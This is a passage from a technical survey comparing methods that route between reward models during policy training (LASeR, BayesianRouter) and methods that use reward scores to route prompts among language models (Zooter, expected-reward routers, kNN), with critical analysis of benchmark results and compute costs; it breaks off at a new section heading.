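The agreement ensemble runs all four reward models on 100 pairs per prompt and keeps the ten on which they agree most. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated runs with five random seeds, Zephyr averaged 74.8%, the agreement ensemble 75.3% and LASeR 76.4%. LASeR's standard deviation was below 0.3 points on every dataset, so its lead on StrategyQA and GSM8K is unlikely to be due to chance in training. On MMLU it led the agreement ensemble by only 0.25 points, which is within the variation between runs. LASeR also did best with Mistral-7B as the policy, averaging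 60.74% against 59.30% for the leaderboard's best reward model.

The classifier is the closest thing in this comparison to a router trained in advance, and it did slightly worse than random choice, possibly because of its training labels. For each RewardBench pair, the label was the reward model that ranked the pair correctly with the largest score difference. Score differences aren't comparable between reward models, so the classifier may have learned to favour the model with the widest spread of scores.

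It is less clear that LASeR gained from matching reward models to prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also ran it with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that does not use context. Exp3 averaged 76.39% on the same three datasets, no worse than LinUCB, while NeuralUCB, a more flexible contextual algorithm, reached 76.83%. On these datasets, a bandit could achieve almost all of the gain without using the prompt.

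WildChat offers more variety. A GPT-4o judge compared responses from policies trained in different ways, with a correction for length, and LASeR's policy won:

- 56.34% of comparisons against training with Zephyr
- 59.02% against Eurus
- 63.47% against Qwen
- 66.72% against OLMo
- 71.45% against cycling through the four in order
- 72.69% against averaging their scores
- 78.33% against random choice

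LASeR beats random choice by more than it beats any of the four reward models used alone. Random mixing therefore seems to have been worse than using even the weakest model throughout, although on the reasoning datasets it nearly matched Zephyr. Conflicting labels between batches might explain random choice's poor results. Training length could also have contributed, because the researchers ran the random and cycling baselines for 25 iterations and the other methods for ten, stopping each at convergence. The comparison with Zephyr is a better measure of what LASeR adds.

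LASeR can also learn without training the policy. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the chosen reward model ranked Llama's responses for best-of-n sampling, and a log-likelihood loss replaced the DPO loss as the bandit reward. LASeR reached an F1 score of 37.47 on questions about a single document, compared with 35.12 for the leaderboard's best reward model. On summarization, LASeR scored 34.13 and that reward model scored 34.26 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

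### BayesianRouter's results

Wu and Lu trained a different Llama 3 policy with a pool of four other reward models and reran LASeR in the same set-up. The table shows win rates against the starting policy, mostly as judged by GPT-4, for the first three benchmarks and accuracies for the last two.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
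| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| Best single reward model for each benchmark | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| LASeR (rerun) | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Random reward model for each pair | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |

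BayesianRouter leads on all five benchmarks, even against the best single reward model chosen in hindsight. The margins are small, at two of 80 prompts on MT-Bench, about 15 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K, and about ten of 2,809 on MMLU. Wu and Lu report no repeated runs for these results in either the preprint or the published version. The published version averages three runs, but only for a side test of the offline router. Leading on all five benchmarks is encouraging, but the first three test the same trained policy, so their results aren't independent.

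Without the offline scores, the bandit did worse than the best single reward model on every benchmark. LASeR, which also starts without such scores, did worse still, and on MT-Bench it fell below random choice.

### Replaying pairs with known labels

Wu and Lu tested whether a router picked reward models that gave the right labels, which benchmark scores don't measure. They replaced the policy's responses with 2,939 labelled pairs from RewardBench 2, the same pairs used earlier to estimate headroom. The policy trained on whatever label the chosen reward model gave. Annotation accuracy is the share of these labels that matched the human ones.

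| Method | Annotation accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.64% |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 85.68% |
| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23% |

BayesianRouter labelled about 17 more pairs correctly than the best single reward model, which is roughly 5% of the headroom. LASeR captured −17% of the headroom. It beat random choice by about 31 pairs, but a developer with this pool would have done better to use the best single reward model throughout.

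The replay also gives some evidence about the loss signal. In a variant of the online stage that uses more compute, every reward model labels the pair, and the chosen model gets a bandit reward of 1 if its loss is no higher than the average. A pair has only two possible labels, and therefore two possible losses, so the chosen model gets the 1 when its label matches the policy's preference or when all the models give the same label. This rule raised the annotation accuracy of the online stage from 85.68% to 87.72%.

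A reward model's agreement with the policy was evidently a fair guide to whether it was right in this experiment, and the varying difficulty of the pairs had obscured much of that signal in the ordinary version. But 87.72% is almost exactly the accuracy of the best single reward model, so the router may have learned to use that model most of the time. The variant also needs a call to every reward model for every pair, which loses the main saving from routing. Comparing the chosen model with a random three of the four gave 87.38%.

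### Why the two sets of results conflict

In its developers' own experiments, LASeR beats every reward model in its pool. In Wu and Lu's rerun, it loses to the best one on all five benchmarks. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Original experiments | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool | Four 7-billion-parameter chat models, which score a response by how probable they find it | Four purpose-built reward models, three of them with 3 billion parameters or fewer |
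| Responses and pairs per prompt | 30 and 10 | 6 and 4 |
| Length of training | 10 iterations | 1 pass over the prompts |
| Loss on reasoning tasks | DPO plus a log-likelihood term | DPO only |

Training length probably matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bandit rewards for each reward model stabilized only after six to eight iterations, while the rerun stopped after one pass. LASeR also learns slowly because it gets one observation per batch, while BayesianRouter gets 64. If the replay used batches of 64 pairs, as the main runs did, LASeR made only about 46 choices among four reward models, with a context of thousands of numbers.

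The pools also differed in how much a bandit could gain by choosing among reward models. In the original pool, Qwen was far ahead of OLMo and Eurus on reasoning and far behind them on chat, and a bandit can detect gaps of that size even from a poor signal. In the rerun, one reward model was the best or close to it in almost every domain, so choosing by domain could have gained little, and exploring mostly meant using worse models. When Nguyen and colleagues checked labelling accuracy, a bandit trained on WildChat that picked reward models for RewardBench pairs was right more often than any of the four models alone. That result and the replay can both be correct, given how much the pools differ.

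WildChat's single-category batches may also have helped LASeR, and Wu and Lu describe no such grouping in their rerun. The size of the exploration bonus is another possible cause, since a small α could produce the early collapse they observed. The annotation accuracy of 85.54% is close to what two of the four reward models achieve alone (85.34% and 85.88%). This is consistent with LASeR having settled on one of them, but a mixture of all four could give the same figure.

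BayesianRouter's lead over LASeR is weak evidence of how well Thompson sampling works, because BayesianRouter also had an offline stage that used human labels. The version without that stage is a fairer comparison. In the replay, it labelled only about four more pairs correctly than LASeR, even though it chose a reward model for every pair and based that choice on both responses.

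## Using reward scores to route prompts among language models

LASeR and BayesianRouter pick a reward model to label a policy's responses. Other methods do the reverse and use a single reward model's scores to train a router that picks among finished language models, based on which one answers each kind of prompt best. These methods aim to give users better answers without training a new language model.

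Developers can also use reward scores without a router. In reward model ranking, every language model in the pool answers the prompt, a reward model scores the answers, and the user gets the top one. This works like best-of-n sampling, except that the responses come from different models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, class such methods as ensembles after inference and routing as an ensemble before inference, because a router picks one model before any model responds. They also describe cascades, which try models one at a time, usually from smallest to largest, and stop at the first acceptable response.

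Ranking has a quality advantage because the reward model scores the actual answers and can reject a bad one from a usually good model. A router can only predict how well each model will do, but it avoids running every model in the pool.

### How Zooter learns from reward scores

Zooter, a 2023 router by Lu and colleagues, predicts the result of reward model ranking from the prompt alone. It routes prompts among six 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama family: four general assistants (WizardLM, Vicuna, OpenChat and Llama-2-Chat), a code specialist (WizardCoder) and a maths specialist (WizardMath).

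The researchers collected 47,986 training prompts covering 6,270 topic tags and removed any prompt that shared six consecutive words with their test benchmarks. All six models answered every prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, QwenRM, scored the roughly 288,000 answers. The prompts needed no reference answers or human labels.

For each prompt, a softmax turns the scores into a target distribution over the language models:

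tᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

Suppose three models receive scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax targets are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores were 2, 1.99 and 0 instead, the top two models would have almost equal targets, but a label naming only the highest-scoring model would be the same in both cases.

The router is a small language model with 86 million parameters that reads the prompt and outputs its own distribution z. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. In the form usual for this kind of training, the loss is

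L = Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ / zᵢ)

If the router starts by giving each of the three models an equal share, the loss is 0.27. Training a small model to reproduce a larger system's output is called distillation, so this method is reward distillation. Once trained, the router sends each prompt to the model with the largest share.

Adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt leaves the targets unchanged, so the arbitrary level of a reward model's scores doesn't matter, but their spread does. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would give targets of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, which the router would learn almost nothing from, while scores of 20, 10 and 0 would give the first model a target above 0.999. A developer who switches to a reward model with a different scale would need to rescale its scores first.

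### Smoothing the scores by topic

Each score comes from a fallible reward model judging a single answer, so the targets are noisy. Lu and colleagues reduced the noise with the topic tags. They averaged each language model's scores over all the training prompts with the same tag, then mixed that average with the score on the individual prompt:

r* = β × (score on this prompt) + (1 − β) × (average score for the tag)

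The earlier prompt, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, might belong to a topic on which the models average 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. With β = 0.3, the mixed scores are 0.95, 1.35 and 0.70, and the targets become 0.31, 0.46 and 0.24. The second model now has the largest target, although the first gave the best answer to this prompt.

The researchers compared settings of β by mean task rank, a model's average position across the test subsets, where 1 is best. Individual scores alone gave a rank of 2.34, tag averages alone gave 2.06, and the best mixture, with β = 0.3, gave 1.97. Most of the benefit therefore came from the tag averages, which measure how well each model does on a topic, and adding individual scores helped only a little. Tag averages helped most on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, where the rank was 2.25 with tags alone and 3.25 with individual scores alone.

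The researchers attribute the poor result without tags to noise in the reward scores. That is plausible, but averaging also makes the targets more even, which can help a small network regardless of topic. Averaging over random groups of prompts would have separated the two effects. The researchers also chose β on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, so the mixture's small lead over tags alone may not hold elsewhere.

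### Zooter's results against the models in its pool

Lu and colleagues tested Zooter on 26 subsets of four groups of benchmarks. GPT-4 judges the responses in three of the groups, AlpacaEval, FLASK and MT-Bench. The fourth group consists of MMLU, GSM8K and the HumanEval programming problems, all three of which have checkable answers.

| | AlpacaEval | FLASK | MT-Bench | Checkable answers | Mean task rank | Share of subsets ranked first |
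| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.91 | 3.88 | 6.72 | 32.3 | 2.23 | 31% |
| WizardLM | 0.89 | 3.89 | 7.15 | 44.2 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Zooter | 0.93 | 3.89 | 7.11 | 34.2 | 1.94 | 44% |
| Ranking with QwenRM | 0.92 | 4.04 | 7.26 | 38.6 | 1.58 | 67% |
| Ranking with UltraRM | 0.92 | 4.06 | 7.18 | 40.1 | 1.53 | 72% |
| Ranking with an oracle | 0.98 | 4.56 | 8.25 | 75.3 | 1.00 | 100% |

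Zooter came first on more subsets than Llama-2-Chat, which the researchers treat as the best single model on average. It also beat ranking responses with three of the five reward models they tried, but not with QwenRM, the reward model used to train it. Zooter thus achieved part of the gain from running six models while running only one per prompt.

The claim that Zooter beats the best single model depends on choosing Llama-2-Chat as that model. WizardLM has a better mean rank than Llama-2-Chat and scores higher in three of the four benchmark groups. Zooter is ahead of WizardLM on AlpacaEval, level with it on FLASK, slightly behind on MT-Bench, and ten points behind on questions with checkable answers. Sending every prompt to WizardLM instead of using Zooter would have lost little on conversation and gained a lot on maths, code and knowledge.

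WizardLM's mean rank is also better than Zooter's, 1.83 against 1.94, but these two numbers aren't quite comparable. Ranking with QwenRM, with UltraRM and with the oracle each gets a rank of 1.00 on FLASK, despite different scores, so the table seems to rank each system separately against the six language models, and the six only against one another. If Zooter were included in WizardLM's ranking, WizardLM's rank would worsen by one on every subset where Zooter scored higher, and the order would reverse if that happened on more than about 11% of subsets. The 44% also isn't a possible share of 26 subsets, since 11 would be 42% and 12 would be 46%. The scores are safer to compare, and they don't show that Zooter beat the strongest model in its pool.

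### Predicting the expected reward

Zooter's targets compare the models' answers to each prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev and colleagues instead separately predict the average reward each language model would earn if it answered the prompt many times.

ER(model, x) = average of r(x, y) over the model's responses y to prompt x

The researchers took 4,000 prompts, divided equally among general chat, instruction following, maths and coding. Five Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the average score of the 32 was the value to predict. An existing embedding model turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers, and the researchers fitted a linear formula for each language model to predict the average reward from those numbers. They trained on half the prompts, tested on the other half, and repeated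 this with three small reward models.

This might not have worked, because the level of the scores is undetermined and the average reward could have shifted arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that a reward model learns a roughly common scale across prompts because its training data contains many prompts and only a few responses to each.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in average reward that the predictions explain. Zero means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. Each range covers the five language models.

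| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Maths | Instruction following | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The predictions are useful overall but weak for maths and instruction following under two of the reward models. The figures for all prompts look better partly because reward models score some of the four categories higher than others, and the formula can distinguish the categories.

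R² also doesn't directly measure how well a router can pick the higher-scoring model for each prompt. Suppose one model scores 5 on easy prompts and 1 on hard ones, while another scores 4 and 0. Both models' scores are easy to predict, but the first model always scores higher, so routing between them can't improve the score. The researchers therefore tested whether the difference between two models' predicted scores showed which model's response would score higher. It did so about as well as a classifier trained directly on comparisons between the two models.

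They acknowledge that averaging has a weakness, since a few superb responses can give a model a high average. For example, if model A always scores 1, and model B scores 0 nine times out of ten and 20 the other time, B's average is 2. A router that uses expected reward therefore picks B, although A gives the better response 90% of the time. Zooter's softmax would favour A, because A's average target is 0.66. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that a large enough difference in averages guarantees a high win rate when each model's scores stay close to their average.

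### Routing under a cost limit

Predicted rewards can be weighed against cost. For each prompt, the router picks the model with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ × cost

where cost is proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has a predicted reward of 3.0 and an 8-billion-parameter model has 2.6. If λ is 0.005 per billion parameters, the values are 2.65 and 2.56, and the router picks the large model. If λ is 0.01, they are 2.30 and 2.52, and it picks the small one. To stay within a budget, a developer raises λ until the average cost is low enough. The large model then answers only the prompts on which its predicted advantage is greatest.

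Hasanaliyev and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the expected reward of the best model for a prompt and that of the chosen model. At any given cost, their router had lower regret than using one model for every prompt or choosing models at random. It also had lower regret than the same router with its choices shuffled among the prompts. Shuffling keeps the total cost the same, so the gain came from matching models to prompts.

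A stronger baseline was a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. The router beat this rule with the OpenAssistant and InternLM reward models. With GRM-2B, the rule had slightly lower regret at one point on the cost curve, because a single model did best on most of the prompts in some categories.

Zooter performed about as well as the new router in these tests, and the researchers infer that Zooter works because expected reward is predictable. But the new router is easier to extend. To add a language model, a developer collects and scores that model's responses and fits one more formula. Zooter would have to be retrained, because its output covers the whole pool of models.

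These experiments measure regret in the reward model's own units, so low regret means high scores, not necessarily better answers. Another test, on 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, used correct answers in place of a reward model. The router did better than Zooter and nearly matched the best model for each category. This is good evidence for the prediction method, but without a reward model, the test can't show whether reward scores lead a router to correct answers.

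### Learned routers and simple baselines

Both methods need a learned predictor, but a much simpler router may perform as well. The usual comparison is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which stores the training prompts and how well each language model did on them. For a new prompt, it finds the k most similar stored prompts and picks the model that did best on those. If model A answered 15 of the 20 nearest prompts correctly and model B answered 12, the router picks A.

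Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that well-tuned k-nearest neighbours (kNN) matched the leading learned routers and often beat them. Li's explanation is that a language model tends to perform similarly on similar prompts, so a router can predict its performance from its results on nearby prompts, and needs less data than a router that must fit a complex function.

The test of twenty small language models by Li and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a paper on how to measure what routing can gain, compiles the average scores. The best single model scored 68.0 and the oracle 91.6. Avengers, a router that groups similar prompts and trains no neural network, scored 71.9, the highest of the routers listed, which closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. RouterDC, which trains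 a network to match prompts with models, scored 61.3, well below the best single model. In a separate test with 13 flagship models, the commercial router OpenRouter also failed to beat the best single model.

In the broadest comparison, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group unconnected with Zooter, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. Zooter had the highest average accuracy, 77.01%, but kNN reached 76.95%, and the researchers found no significant difference among the top five methods on any benchmark. The oracle was 10.6 to 29.4 points above the best routers. Their version of Zooter learned from task scores, such as whether an answer was correct, so its good result supports the router's design but doesn't show how well it can learn from a reward model's scores.

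To test how much of this gap was due to luck, the researchers had each model answer each question ten times and used the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck in single answers accounts for little of the gap. The routers seem to have trouble predicting which model will succeed. Questions that only a few of the models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for more than half of the gap on every one. On these questions, the routers still mostly picked the models that were strongest overall.

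The researchers increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 prompts, used a larger encoder to read them, and trained the encoder along with the router. Average accuracy across eight learned routers rose slightly, from 68.14% to 69.38%. But kNN also reached 69.38% with the larger dataset and encoder, without training the encoder. The researchers suggest that routers may need the start of each model's response as input, which would reduce the saving from choosing a model in advance.

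kNN isn't always a strong choice, however. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, compared routers on seven sets of factual questions, scored by the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| kNN | 0.265 |
| GraphRouter | 0.297 |
| RouterDC | 0.314 |
| Largest model for every question | 0.338 |
| Router-R1 | 0.414 |
| ReCal | 0.481 |

Always using the largest model beat every router that chooses a model once, based on the question. This can happen when the models differ greatly in size and the comparison ignores cost, because the largest model is then the right choice for most questions. For this reason, *LLMRouter* (2026), a software library for building and testing routers, includes "always the largest" and "always the smallest" as standard baselines.

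Router-R1 and ReCal did better, but they use a language model trained with reinforcement learning. This model reasons about the question and can call other models several times before it answers. Part of their lead may come from combining several models' answers, which a router that picks one model can't do.

### Errors inherited from the reward model

A router that learns from reward scores also learns the reward model's mistakes. Zooter's results on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval show how much these can reduce performance. WizardLM alone averaged 44.2 on the three, but using a reward model to choose among all six models' answers gave at most 40.1. The oracle scored 75.3, so the pool often contained a right answer that the reward model did not select. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reward models of the time could not reliably judge knowledge, maths and code. Zooter learned from one of these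 reward models and scored 34.2.

Reward models have improved since 2023, but even the leading Skywork model scores a wrong answer highest on more than a fifth of the maths prompts in RewardBench 2.

Smoothing and repeated sampling reduce random errors in the scores but not a consistent bias. Suppose two language models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the reward model adds half a point for length. The model with longer answers then leads by 0.5 points on every topic, whether the developer averages over 32 responses or over thousands of prompts with the same tag. Zooter's training target would give that model a probability of 62%, and both Zooter and a router based on expected reward would send it every prompt.

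When answers can be checked, a developer can avoid this problem by training the router on correctness, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues did with MMLU-Pro. Open-ended prompts have no such check, so the developer would need people to compare the routed answers to find out whether higher reward meant better answers.

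## Counting what a router costs

Zooter saves money in an obvious way, because one language model answers each prompt instead of six. The saving from routing among reward models is harder to work out, because scoring is only one part of policy training and the router adds costs of its own. A developer can calculate the full bill in five steps:

1. Count the scoring calls for each prompt, giving more weight to calls to larger reward models.
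2. Add the router's own computation, which includes encoding the text, choosing a reward model and updating the router afterwards.
3. Add up the memory needed to hold the pool, since this affects the number of GPUs.
4. Add the one-off cost of labelling data for the router and training it.
5. Count the training steps until the policy stops improving.

These combine into

total GPU-hours = one-off cost + number of GPUs × number of steps × hours per step

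Each training step includes generating responses, routing, scoring, and updating the policy. Suppose a step takes 100 seconds with an ensemble of four equal reward models that run one after another, and scoring takes 40 of them. Running one model instead of four cuts scoring to 10 seconds and the step to 70, so training is only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Scoring calls for one prompt

In BayesianRouter's experiments, the policy generates six responses to each prompt, and Wu and Lu form four pairs from them. Each of the four reward models in the pool scores one response at a time.

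| | Calls per prompt | Calls per batch of 16 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model | 6 | 96 |
| Router that chooses once per batch | 6 | 96 |
| Router that chooses for each pair | up to 8 | up to 128 |
| Ensemble of four | 24 | 384 |

Routing each pair separately can take more calls than using one model, because different models may have to score the same response. For example, if the router sends responses A and B to one model but A and C to another, both models score A. The four pairs take at most eight calls, two for each pair. The average is about 7.2 calls if the pairs are random and the router picks every model equally often.

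Calls to larger models also take more computation. The four models have about 7, 3, 2 and 0.6 billion parameters. Computation can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of calls to each model by its size in billions of parameters and adding the results. This gives 76 per prompt for the ensemble and about 23 for a router that uses the models equally. The 3-billion-parameter model, which labelled pairs most accurately in the replay test, uses 18 when run alone. The router's small encoder adds less than 1.

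### What "O(1) calls" leaves out

Wu and Lu describe routing as needing O(1) reward model calls, compared with O(N) for an ensemble. O(1) means that the number of calls for each pair stays the same however many models are in the pool. The description is correct, but it ignores constant factors, such as the difference between 6 calls and 8, and covers only calls made during policy training.

The encoder's overhead doesn't depend on the number of reward models. Wu and Lu state that this is true of the whole router, but Thompson sampling takes more compute with each model added, although its draws take little compute compared with running a reward model. Memory use and one-off labelling are larger overheads than the draws, and both also grow with each model added.

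Every reward model has to judge the offline router's 50,402 training pairs. Of these, 11,943 come from RM-Bench, which reuses its responses in several pairs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes RM-Bench as 1,327 prompts with six responses each. If each model scores every response only once, the full training set needs 84,880 calls per model, or about 340,000 for the pool of four.

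Compared with the ensemble, the router saves at least 16 calls per prompt during policy training. It therefore has to handle about 21,000 prompts to save as many calls as the labelling used. Wu and Lu's chat run had 20,000 prompts and their GSM8K run had 7,465, so neither would reach that number alone, but the two would exceed it together with their run on 11,233 MMLU prompts. The human labels came from public datasets, but a developer in a specialised field might also have to pay for new ones.

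### The time LASeR takes

LASeR needs no labelled pairs, so its main overhead is the bandit's computation. For each reward model, the bandit inverts a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Nguyen and colleagues measured this at 1.27 seconds per batch, compared with 36.39 seconds for a forward and backward pass of the policy. The bandit therefore adds about 3.5% to the time for that pass, and a smaller percentage to the time for the whole step, which also includes generating and scoring 30 responses per prompt.

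A more elaborate bandit can take much longer to train. Training took an average of 5.92 hours with LinUCB, 6.26 with Exp3 and 10.27 with NeuralUCB, which uses a small neural network to predict bandit rewards. NeuralUCB was half a point more accurate than LinUCB but took 73% longer.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that on GSM8K, LASeR trained about twice as fast as the ensemble that averages scores and three times as fast as cycling through the reward models in order. The two speed-ups have different causes. LASeR and the ensemble both ran for ten iterations, so LASeR finished sooner than the ensemble because its iterations were shorter. The ensemble does four times as much scoring but takes only about twice as long, so if nothing else differed, scoring would account for about a third of LASeR's training time.

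Cycling through the models uses one reward model per batch, as LASeR does, but it ran for 25 iterations, the same number as random selection. If all iterations took equally long, the extra ones would account for a factor of 2.5 in LASeR's threefold speed-up. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from faster convergence.

Faster convergence saves time, but how much depends on when the researchers stop training. Nguyen and colleagues used a threshold on a development-set metric to decide when to stop, and every method ran for either ten or 25 iterations, which is a coarse measure of convergence speed. Comparing the time each method takes to reach the same accuracy would be more informative. Training with a single reward model took ten iterations, the same as LASeR, and involves no bandit or switching between models, so it should take no longer than LASeR.

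### Keeping the pool in memory

A router that can pick any reward model at any moment needs all of them in memory, just as an ensemble does. A developer can instead load each model when the router picks it, but loading takes time. Nguyen and colleagues give this loading time as a reason for choosing one reward model per batch of 16 prompts instead of one per prompt. If a router chooses a model for each pair, a developer can still reduce loading by grouping the pairs in a batch by reward model.

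The router takes little memory compared with a reward model. LASeR's four matrices hold about 67 million numbers, which take roughly 0.3 gigabytes at four bytes each (the paper gives a count of 1.6 million parameters). One of its 7-billion-parameter reward models takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Wu and Lu added four reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to the original pool, making eight, and timed training on GSM8K on a server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. The largest model needs about 64 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it took two GPUs. Four other models had a GPU each, and the three smallest shared one, which left one GPU for training the policy. The majority vote and LASeR both used this arrangement. The baselines with one reward model could also train the policy on the GPUs that the other reward models would have occupied.

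BayesianRouter was slower than training with the fastest single reward model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It was faster than training with the majority vote or with the slowest single model, which has 32 billion parameters. LASeR was slightly faster than BayesianRouter because it reuses vectors that the policy has already computed. Every method used the same eight GPUs, so the order is the same in GPU-hours.

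Being faster than the slowest model is a weak test, since BayesianRouter sends that model only some of the pairs. The comparison with the majority vote is more useful, but it depends on the hardware. When all eight reward models run in parallel on separate GPUs, the majority vote takes only as long as the slowest one. A router then saves time mainly by sending fewer pairs to that model. If it still sends half of them there, scoring can be at most about twice as fast as with the majority vote.

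A pool of small models needs much less memory. The weights of Wu and Lu's four original models take about 25 gigabytes in total, so they could fit together on one of these GPUs.

### Training and running domain routers

Namgoong and colleagues also trained the reward models themselves, so their bill includes that cost. They compared their routed systems, built on a network of 185 million parameters, with a single reward model built on one of 435 million:

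| | Training time for one epoch | Part spent on the router | Time to score one input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single large reward model | 17,392 s | none | 0.08 s |
| RODOS | 7,355 s | 2,426 s | 0.08 s |
| ARLISS | 7,067 s | 2,328 s | 0.19 s |
| MoRE | 5,010 s | not separate | 0.04 s |

The routed systems trained in less than half the time, but much of this saving probably comes from the smaller network. Memory limits also meant the large model had to train in batches of 8 instead of 32. Namgoong and colleagues don't report the training time for an ordinary reward model on the smaller network, but the RODOS figures allow an estimate. Its five reward models each train on one dataset, so together they make one pass over all the data, which takes 4,929 seconds. An ordinary model of the same size should take about as long, which would mean that RODOS takes about 49% longer to train because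 of the router.

Separate reward models can save time when a developer adds a small domain. For Oasst, the smallest dataset, training a new reward model took 235 seconds and training the router took 2,426, a total of 2,661. Retraining a single ordinary reward model on all the data would take nearly twice as long. For the large Anthropic dataset, training the new reward model and the router would take 5,194 seconds in total, which saves no time over retraining the single model.

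ARLISS takes more than twice as long as RODOS to score an input, because it has to switch adapters between routing and scoring. The researchers timed one input at a time, but during policy training a developer could route a whole batch first and then load each adapter once, which should remove most of the delay. Parameter counts are a poor guide to these times, since ARLISS took 0.19 seconds with either 197 million or 76 million parameters.

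### When routing saves money

Routing can't use fewer scoring calls than one small reward model, so a developer who already has a good one would need a gain in accuracy to justify the expense. Routing can save money when the alternative is an ensemble or a costly judge. To save money over a costly judge, prices within the pool must differ widely and the router must send most inputs to the cheap models. If a cheap model costs 1 per pair and an expensive one costs 10, sending 20% of pairs to the expensive one costs 2.8 per pair on average. If the expensive one costs only 1.5, the same split averages 1.1, which saves 0.4 per pair before the router's own costs.

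Xu and colleagues tested a pool with a large price gap. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judges every pair and estimates its own uncertainty, and the most uncertain pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, they measured:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 107 s | 87.3% |
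| 9.2% | 245 s | 89.2% |
| 24.1% | 540 s | 90.6% |
| 42.5% | 609 s | 91.6% |
| All | 1,113 s | 92.3% |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs gave 86% of the gain in accuracy for 55% of the time. The number of calls understates the time needed because uncertain pairs take longer to judge. Sending 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds when they were chosen for uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random, so the uncertain pairs added about 70% more time than random ones. The times also depend on the researchers' limit of 200 DeepSeek-R1 requests a minute.

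The options in a pool can also differ in compute without needing more memory. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) route between two modes of the same judge, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens as answering directly, depending on the dataset. On data like its training set, the router matched the accuracy of always reasoning at about half the cost.

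A router can exceed its budget when the data changes. If reasoning costs 3.4 times as much as a direct answer, a router with an average budget of twice the direct cost can use reasoning on 42% of pairs. On a dataset where reasoning costs 4.7 times as much, using it on the same share raises the average to about 2.5 times the direct cost. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving costly examples more weight in training. The router then stayed within its budget on a dataset with costlier pairs, but it was less accurate.

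LASeR and BayesianRouter don't take price into account, so any saving from using cheaper models is accidental. Wu and Lu leave the trade-off between accuracy and cost to future work. A developer could add a cost penalty like those used in some routers that choose between language models.

Using the same router for several training runs spreads out the one-off work of training it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a bandit on WildChat, froze it, and used it to choose reward models while training a new policy on the reasoning datasets. Average accuracy was 76.24%, compared with 76.32% for a bandit that learned during the run, so the later run didn't need to repeat the exploration.

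## Testing whether a router generalises

Reusing a router across training runs saves money only if it still chooses well in the new run. Four things can change between runs:

- The prompts are new but of a familiar kind, such as unseen maths problems for a router trained on maths.
- The prompts come from a new domain, such as legal questions for a router trained on maths and chat.
- The policy has changed, so it writes different responses to the same prompts.
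- The pool contains a new reward model.

A single "out-of-distribution" score often combines the effects of several changes from the training data. If a router trained on one policy's maths answers fails on another policy's legal answers, the developer can't tell whether the new subject or the new policy caused the failure. It is better to test one change at a time. Each test needs labelled pairs of responses and every reward model's output on them.

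### New prompts of a known kind

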